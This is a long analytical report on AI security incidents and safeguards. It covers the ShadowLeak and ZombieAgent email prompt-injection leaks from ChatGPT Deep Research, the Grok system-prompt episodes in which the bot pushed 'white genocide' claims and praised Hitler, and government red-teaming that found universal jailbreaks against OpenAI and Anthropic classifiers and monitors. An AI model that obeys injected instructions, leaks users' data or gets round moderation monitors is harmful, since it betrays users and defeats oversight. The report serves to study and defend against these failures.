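Researchers without early access found a different flaw in another OpenAI agent at about the same time. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that reads many web pages, or a user's connected accounts, and writes a report. Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel of the security company Radware showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Deep Research send private information from a mailbox to an attacker. Radware (2025) named the flaw ShadowLeak.

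Radware calls the attack "zero-click" and says it needed no prompts. The victim did not have to open the email, but did have to give Deep Research a task that involved reading the inbox (The Record, *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). EchoLeak had the same requirement.

In EchoLeak, Copilot produced an answer, and the employee's browser made the request that sent the data out. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research made the request itself from OpenAI's servers. A tester watching the browser's network traffic could therefore have caught EchoLeak but not ShadowLeak. The rows below on what the user and the employer could see come from Radware's description, and the other rows follow from how the product worked.

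| Observer | What they could see of the leak |
|---|---|
| User | Nothing unusual |
| User's employer | Traffic between the user's machine and OpenAI, but not the request carrying the data |
| Email provider | OpenAI reading a mailbox that the user had connected |
| Attacker | The data arriving |
| OpenAI | The outgoing request, if it kept a record |

Like Aim Labs with EchoLeak, Radware's researchers could confirm the leak because they controlled the server that received the data. Someone investigating a real theft wouldn't have had access to that server. Radware sells security products and has a reason to stress what customers can't detect, but its claim here follows from the location of the request, because a company can't inspect traffic that never crosses its network.

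A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. This is weak evidence that no one had, since Radware couldn't see OpenAI's outgoing traffic. OpenAI could have checked, but its spokesperson didn't mention past attacks in the statement The Record quoted.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Radware says OpenAI notified it of the fix on September 3, while The Record reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw by early August and marked the report as resolved on September 3. The repair therefore probably took about seven weeks. Radware published its findings on September 18.

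OpenAI fixed the flaws behind CAISI's attack far faster than it fixed ShadowLeak, which Radware reported. CAISI was working with OpenAI under an agreement, while Radware used a public channel where OpenAI also has to sort through everyone else's reports. ShadowLeak may also have been harder to fix than a software bug, because it relied on persuading the agent to misuse an ability it was supposed to have. With one case of each, it isn't possible to say whether the reporting route or the type of flaw mattered more.

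OpenAI later published a success rate that seems to be for ShadowLeak. Its 2026 article on resisting injection describes but doesn't name a 2025 attack that outside researchers reported, and the details match Radware's. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. The match with CAISI's figure is a coincidence, because the two attacks had different targets and effects.

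In January 2026, after the first repair, Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, a flaw in the guardrails that OpenAI had deployed against prompt injection. As in the earlier attack, data left from OpenAI's servers without passing through the customer's network. Babo had reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

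OpenAI has since described a more general defence, called Safe Url, which now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that Safe Url checks the exact address instead of relying on a list of trusted sites, the kind of safeguard that failed in EchoLeak. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, collects addresses from the public web. If an address is in that collection, the agent may open it automatically. An address newly built from a user's private data almost certainly won't be there, so the system either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user before the address is opened.

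The warning gives users a chance to notice a leak they would otherwise not see. OpenAI presents Safe Url as one layer among several and promises only that it will stop data from leaking quietly through a web address. It probably wouldn't have stopped CAISI's attack, because the attacker controlled the computer and might not have needed the agent to open a link.

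## System prompts and the Grok incidents of 2025

The researchers who attacked Copilot and ChatGPT Agent had to sneak instructions into the text a model reads. An operator's staff can write instructions directly into the system prompt, and models generally give those more weight than anything the user types. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced two public scandals involving its chatbot Grok to such instructions. An employee had changed the prompt without approval in the first case, and a software update had accidentally added old instructions in the second.

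### How a prompt change reaches users

The operator writes most of a system prompt, but others may contribute. xAI writes the prompts for its own Grok products, and businesses that build on its API write theirs. xAI also adds some of its own text to the start of API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

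Software assembles the system prompt from pieces. The Grok prompt that xAI published in May 2025 was a template, and the software included some passages only when features such as search or memory were on. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes part of it. Anyone who can edit the template or the code that fills it in can change what the model reads.

An edit to a system prompt affects all new conversations as soon as the servers load it, while training a new behaviour into a model often takes weeks or months. Prompts also change a lot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies and found that a new version could add and remove thousands of words.

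A safety test evaluates a model together with the system prompt in use at the time. Editing the prompt leaves the model's name and weights unchanged, so a tester has no obvious sign that the old result may no longer apply.

### Measuring the effect of a prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept users' requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of clarity with three wordings per level. They tested the prompts on 13 models and collected about 2.4 million usable responses.

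A model may refuse more unsafe requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become readier to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

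*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate safe from unsafe requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

Prompts mostly changed *c*. It averaged 0.553 when the prompt prioritized answering and 0.302 when it prioritized refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, this drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The effect on *d′* was smaller and varied between models. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

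The study's numbers are only a rough guide to real products. Three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used for the refusal analysis, while the others answered 850. A small language model sorted the responses, and one person checked a limited sample. Each prompt had a single priority, whereas real prompts combine many. All eight priorities were reasonable, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a careless or malicious edit.

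### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On May 14, 2025, it started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that one question was about a baseball player's statistics.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the words of xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) attributes the edit to an xAI employee. xAI gave no end time, but 404 Media put the length of the episode at a few hours. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone then deleted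 many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining itself late on Thursday.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It promised further checks on employees' edits, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code along with a dated history of changes.

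In an earlier, similar incident in February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, 2025).

The replies alone suggested an added instruction, because Grok had suddenly become fixated on one topic across unrelated questions from many users. Independent researchers got similar replies by adding an instruction of their own, according to Informed Comment (2025). Their experiment showed that an instruction could cause the behaviour, but not where xAI's instruction sat or who had approved it. Some people thought it had come in through a peripheral tool rather than the prompt. When asked, Grok produced a supposed copy of the text, but the AI Futures Project warned that this might be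 a hallucination.

### July 2025: old instructions return

The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated code upstream of the bot and the software began appending obsolete instructions to the model's input. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when the user had not asked for it. xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, some 16 hours after the update. These times come from the company's statement of July 11 and 12, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces in full and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

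xAI's staff found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the text and seeing how the behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok joined in.

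Instructions about tone may have an especially strong effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of 17 models, found that instructions about persona and format deeply changed the models' internal processing, while safety instructions barely changed it. If Grok works the same way, a safety instruction might not have counteracted the other instructions in its prompt.

xAI deleted the instructions, removed the obsolete code and rewrote the surrounding system. It then replayed simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm the repair. It also said it had added monitoring tools and new steps before release, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt.

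xAI said the fault was independent of the language model and affected no other service that used Grok. After the company froze Grok's X account, users could still talk to the chatbot in a private tab, KION reported. A tester who used the private tab or the API would probably have missed the problem. Someone who gave the same thread to both the X account and the private version might have guessed that the fault was in the scaffolding, though the two could also have been running different models.

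xAI was now publishing its prompts, which gave outsiders more evidence than they had in May but led them to the wrong explanation. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* pointed to two lines in the GitHub history, one about bias in the media and one allowing politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed a directive from the prompt on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which made this explanation seem more likely. Days later xAI blamed different text, including a line about offending people that Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted did not appear anywhere in the published history.

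Others suspected a change in the model. Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester, saw the bot answer a question as though it were Musk and took this as a hint that xAI had quietly launched Grok 4 on X before announcing it (Read, *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*). That was a reasonable guess given the replies. xAI's explanation involves no new model, but the company didn't say in its statement which version the bot was running, so outsiders still can't check whether the model had changed.

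### Two failures of change control

*Change control* means recording, reviewing and testing each change to a running system, and keeping a way to reverse it. In May, xAI had a rule that colleagues should review prompt edits, but an employee could evidently put an edit live without that review. The obvious fix is a technical lock that lets only text approved by a second person into the live system.

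Such a lock might not have prevented the July incident, less than eight weeks later, because nobody had to edit the prompt. The old instructions were already in the code, and a change elsewhere brought them back. To catch this, xAI would have needed to inspect the assembled text that the model receives.

xAI says it normally tests a new model on its own and then tests the whole bot, including its prompt and tools. It hasn't said whether the July 7 update went through these tests. If it did, the tests missed the fault, perhaps because they contained too few hostile threads. If it didn't, xAI's process failed to treat upstream code as part of Grok.

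Detection was slow too. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot kept posting for at least three hours after that. The account was public and had many readers, and xAI had promised constant monitoring in May.

xAI evidently kept some records, since it could date both changes to within minutes. It published the July instructions in full but was much vaguer about the May change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* described the May explanation as far from precise about who was responsible or the technical details. Nearly everything known about who edited what, and who should have reviewed it, comes from xAI's own statements.

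Both incidents were also unusually easy to spot. A subtler edit might only raise a model's refusal rate on safe requests from 4% to 7%, as in the example above. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need to send about 900 safe requests before the edit and 900 after. Few outsiders would have the earlier results, and the comparison still wouldn't show that the prompt caused the change.

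### What publication lets outsiders check

Publishing prompts gives outsiders more to examine than any other remedy. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine AI companies in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their deployed models. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions.

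Readers of published system prompts can look for instructions that an operator shouldn't be giving, and compare versions. Willison turned Anthropic's archive of prompts into a series of dated files and used them to write notes on what changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said when asked for its own opinion. xAI adjusted the prompt and published the change (Willison, 2025), so anyone could read the new wording and test whether the behaviour had stopped.

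However, published prompts can leave out a great deal. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that it gives one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other versions remain unpublished. Patsakis and colleagues compared five published Claude prompts with leaked prompts for the same models.

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
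| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

The shares are approximate because they come from a simple classifier that was right on 35 of 48 test passages. Four of the five leaked prompts contained at least three quarters of the published wording, so the figures don't suggest that Anthropic published false text. But the material missing from the published prompts is mostly about tools, which make up much of an agent's attack surface.

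Even when a developer publishes a complete system prompt, an outsider can't tell from the replies whether the running system uses it, because many different prompts would produce the same answers to any manageable set of questions. Developers can also change a prompt without telling users, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

The AI Futures Project argues that companies rarely tell explicit lies, because regulators, investors and journalists punish them more harshly than silence. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. These are sensible defences against deliberate fraud, but they would not have helped in July 2025, when xAI's own staff had to investigate to find out what text Grok was receiving. Willison suggested that xAI's public files should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, instead of by hand. That would help with ordinary edits, but to expose a fault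 like July's, the system would have to publish the assembled text as well as the template.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. This gives regulators a document the public may not have, but it is still a copy, and someone would have to compare it with the prompt in the running system to verify it.

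### The case for keeping prompts secret

Publishing a system prompt could help someone plan an attack, such as by revealing its defences against injected instructions. For this reason, Patsakis and colleagues avoided highlighting individual instructions that could help people evade safeguards, although every prompt they studied was already public. The AI Futures Project, which argues for publication, would still let companies redact details such as especially dangerous weapons techniques, provided they explain why readers should trust the redaction.

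The usual reply is that attackers get the prompts anyway. Of the 407 prompts in Patsakis and colleagues' collection, 376 were leaked or reconstructed. More than half of the companies had a prompt with defensive wording, most often an instruction not to disclose the prompt, and those prompts still ended up in public collections. The collection can't show how often extraction fails, because it contains only prompts that somebody obtained. Still, it is strong evidence that a company shouldn't rely on its prompt staying secret.

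A leaked system prompt is a poor substitute for a published one because an auditor needs to know that the text is complete and current, whereas an attacker can work from a rough copy. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, obtained what looked like its system prompt. Willison pointed out that Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4, and that nobody outside xAI could tell which version the prompt belonged to.

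## Moderation filters tested by the British and American governments

xAI and Anthropic publish some of their system prompts, but companies guard the details of their filters more closely, because attackers could use those details to practise. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic showed their filters to two government bodies. One was CAISI, which also found the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The other was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. Both looked for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. They concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that defeat the safeguards across most requests in a harmful domain, because someone who has one doesn't need to start again with each question.

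### How the safeguards fit together

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, describes a two-stage filter against biological misuse. A small, fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology. If it does, a slower *monitoring model* works out which category of biological threat the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. The two models check the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the final answer, so they filter both input and output. OpenAI also trained the agent's own model to refuse help with weapons and to discuss other risky biology only in general terms.

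Account bans work more slowly. Automated systems and human experts search conversations for people trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI bans these users and in extreme cases may report them to the police. The company expects anyone making such a weapon to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. A filter that misses an occasional message may still be good enough if it catches enough others to get the account banned.

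OpenAI published test results for several of these layers. On hard prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the monitoring model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set. If the layers failed independently, the share of hard prompts that led to a harmful answer reaching the user would be

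(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. This is only an illustration, because the three tests used different material. It is probably too optimistic as well, since wording that fools one model may also fool another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its models' refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, to make such shared failures less likely.

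Someone who sees only a refusal can't tell which of these layers produced it. The refusal may also be a false alarm, since about a third of the content that the monitoring model flagged in the difficult test set was acceptable. There is occasionally a clue on the screen, as OpenAI acknowledges that forbidden material could appear briefly in the agent's visible working before a filter blocked the answer.

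A refusal can also depend on who is asking. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives vetted researchers some help that it refuses to other users, and it may move a suspicious account to a configuration that blocks more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting of the model itself, which refuses more kinds of requests about hacking from accounts that the company considers high-risk. An outsider who sends harmful prompts for a week could trigger these restrictions and measure a stricter product than a new user gets.

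Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that reads the model's answer as it appears and another that reads the input, partly to catch attempts to get around the first. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may help with. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

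### What the testers could see

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of its classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both companies listed the access they had given in posts published on the same day in September 2025. Anthropic's post was *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

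| | OpenAI, for UK AISI | Anthropic, for UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with less protection | Variants with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal rules | Guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| View of each decision | The monitoring model's reasoning | Live classifier scores |
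| Design information | Details of the safeguards' design | Architecture details, known flaws and internal safeguards reports |
| Safeguards switched off | Selected filters, and account bans | Not listed separately |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily at critical times |

Much of this access let the testers examine one component at a time, which Casper and colleagues had complained outsiders could not do. UK AISI could switch off one safeguard to find out whether another would have caught the same message. A model without guardrails shows what a full harmful answer looks like, so testers can judge whether a jailbreak has produced one or only a vague imitation.

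The testers could learn more from the scores and the monitoring model's reasoning than from a plain refusal. A score shows how close the classifier came to the opposite decision. The researchers who found EchoLeak could not see this when they tested Microsoft's injection classifier.

With bans switched off, UK AISI could keep sending prompts that would have got an ordinary user banned, so its work on the filters did not test the bans. OpenAI tested those separately by sending two days of other red teamers' traffic through its review process, and its staff banned the accounts. That test was easy because OpenAI had put every active red teamer in the queue for human review. A patient attacker who spread questions over several accounts would be harder to notice.

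### What they found

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

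OpenAI singled out the end-to-end testing, in which UK AISI attacked the assembled product and found settings that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a very accurate filter could not have blocked this content, because the filter never checked it. Someone testing the filters separately would have had no reason to notice these settings.

The most serious results for ChatGPT Agent in the OpenAI system card are seven universal attacks, which UK AISI found over four rounds of attack and repair. UK AISI began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, and the seven attacks still worked on early versions of the agent, after both the model and the product had changed. OpenAI says it patched all seven. They are probably among the dozen or more reports, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

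The government testers found flaws in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment. Some attacks used injected text to cause misclassification, and others disguised harmful content so that the classifiers failed to detect it. The testers also built an automated system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Anthropic patched or retrained its classifiers in response to several of these findings. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of flaw involved, rather than fixing only that jailbreak.

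Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its staff had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. So does the notice from NIST. Even the AI Security Institute's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI's post. Neither company says how many hours the testers spent or how many attempts failed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the faulty settings were ever live or whether anyone else had exploited them.

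UK AISI has a reason to be tactful about the companies. It has no legal power to make them share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The companies' accounts may still be accurate, and both companies describe failures they could have kept quiet. But outsiders can't check whether they left out anything worse.

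### Would real attackers find the same flaws?

Malicious users can't read the monitoring model's reasoning or switch off bans. OpenAI says that UK AISI's access helped it find some failures that such users would find much harder to reach. If so, the tests might exaggerate the danger, and OpenAI's engineers might have spent time on attacks that no outsider would have discovered.

The bans make this argument fairly convincing for an attacker who has to develop a jailbreak from scratch. By the end of the 2025 project, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many moderation flags along the way. An ordinary user who did the same would probably lose the account before succeeding. However, most of those flags come from developing the jailbreak, so someone who got a finished one from another person would set off far fewer. The faulty product settings are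 worse because content that doesn't trigger moderation gives OpenAI little reason to ban anybody.

Privileged access also makes the search faster, which helps a company repair a product before release. OpenAI had other outsiders test ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates made 179 submissions using a pre-release version of the web interface. OpenAI's risk thresholds were exceeded by 16 of the submissions, though the company judged on review that some of those contained only permitted material. UK AISI's seven universal attacks look much more impressive, but it had longer to work and had already practised on earlier versions. A fair comparison would have one team test the same system with and without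 the extra access, and neither company describes such an experiment.

Attackers without special access can also spend more time than a test allows. When Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break its first classifiers, participants found one universal jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Flaws that only experts can find now may be much easier to find within a year.

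Anthropic's redesign is useful even if no criminal would have discovered that particular jailbreak, because a change to the design can stop many variations of an attack that a patch might miss. Testers who know the design are better placed to identify the faulty part. Those who see only refusals can report that an attack works, but the company then has to find out why.

The objection is a good reason not to use UK AISI's results to forecast how quickly criminals will succeed. But the purpose of the tests was to find and remove flaws, so the objection does little to justify giving testers less access.

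### Filters that read the model's activations

Anthropic's first generation of classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and some attacks linked the two so that each looked harmless alone. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) described the next generation and introduced an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human red teamers but increased computation by 50%.

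Anthropic reduced the computation its filter needs by putting a lighter check in front. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which the model computes anyway while writing its answer. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a more powerful external classifier. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be oversensitive. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation, according to Anthropic, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

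Red teamers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Perez and Sharma counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got good answers to only a few of the questions would not count, though it could still be useful to someone.

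The quality of a jailbroken model's answers also matters, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Anthropic found that certain jailbreaks reduced accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The size of the drop varied, so Anthropic warns that attackers may find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

The change from judging each side separately to judging them together looks like the kind of redesign that the government testers had prompted, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two. It had reported the restructuring four months earlier, and it says "additional adversarial testing" revealed the weaknesses that led to the new classifiers, without naming the testers.

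OpenAI adopted a similar technique in GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. If activations in the two more capable versions suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check before continuing or stopping. If the answer continues, the user may notice only a short delay.

Filters that read a model's activations are harder for outsiders to study than the older filters that read text. A text filter can in principle be run separately on any text, but an activation probe works only with the model whose activations it reads. Testing a probe thoroughly therefore requires some white-box access to the model as well as information about the scaffolding. OpenAI also has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next.

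### Later tests by UK AISI

Publications from the UK AI Security Institute support the companies' claim that safeguards have improved. The time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

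The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of UK AISI's red team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have evidently concentrated on a few subjects, so strong filters there don't show that the rest of the product has them. More capable models were hardly more resistant in Davies' data, where capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

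In 2026 UK AISI repeatedly broke OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, probably describes the same attack. It says the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT.

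GPT-5.6 had stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had searched for universal jailbreaks with more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Its testers could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier labels, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

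OpenAI's own measurements also suggest a weakness in detecting hacking content. On difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of dangerous hacking content, compared with 94.8% of dangerous biology content.

OpenAI made the model itself much harder to jailbreak with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company tested its models without their filters, using prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier versions of GPT. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had trained Astra against some of the same attackers, but half the prompts came from one it had kept out of training. The results show that GPT-5.6 Sol had relied almost entirely on its other safeguards to stop attacks of this kind, and nobody could have learned this from the product's refusals.

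More outside testers can now see how safeguards handle the requests they block. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6's safeguards similar to UK AISI's. For Astra, private testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that these testers found no jailbreak that both defeated the safeguards and preserved the model's abilities, but that its own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. It then worked to block them.

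OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing mentions no government test, so there is no published result to compare with UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from UK AISI (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

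## Undisclosed safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When the filters that the British and American governments tested stop an answer, the user gets a refusal or an error. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a safeguard that gave users no sign it was active. It made the model worse at one kind of work but still let it answer.

### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on the same day. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which had identical weights but more safeguards, went to everyone else. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic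 promised that users would be "informed whenever this occurs" and said that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic left another safeguard out of the announcement but disclosed it on page 13 of the model's system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", the work of building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included designing specialised chips and the software that spreads training across many machines.

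Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied the original. It stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not switch to a different model. Anthropic would instead limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as these:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text the model reads.
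- *Steering vectors* are numbers that the operator's software adds to the model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone, so an operator can load the altered weights for some requests and not others.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own requests could be much larger. If all the affected traffic came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the figure.

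The safeguard became public because people read a 319-page document, not because anyone noticed something odd in Fable 5's answers.

### Why black-box tests could not identify it

Suppose a research group asks Fable 5 for 100 pieces of training code and 62 work, compared with 80 out of 100 on ordinary programming tasks. The model may be worse at training code, the training tasks may be harder, the safeguard may have interfered, or the group may have been unlucky. Running the test many more times would rule out bad luck but not the other explanations.

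The group could also give the training tasks to Opus 4.8. If Opus got 70 right, Fable 5's 62 would look suspicious, though newer models sometimes get worse at particular tasks. If Opus got 55, Fable 5 would look like an improvement, even if it would have scored 80 without the safeguard. The group needs to run the same tasks with the safeguard on and off, which only Anthropic could do.

An auditor with a copy of the model's weights might have missed the safeguard too. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", so Anthropic changed the model's behaviour while the model was serving a request. The auditor would also have needed the software that decided which requests to change and how.

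Even Anthropic had some trouble controlling the safeguards' effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would probably have taken for an ordinary bug. Anthropic also monitored the model for signs of apparent distress and found no increase with the version it launched.

One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, predicted that Chinese developers would recognise the safeguard's weakened answers within a few hours. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full ability. The second argument is stronger if the reduction is subtle, but a large drop below Opus 4.8 would be easier to spot.

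A third commenter's account supports this. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it passed the commenter's request about a machine-learning paper to Opus 4.8. The commenter said the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that users can't rely on their own impression of an answer.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

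Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally strong safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore those terms.

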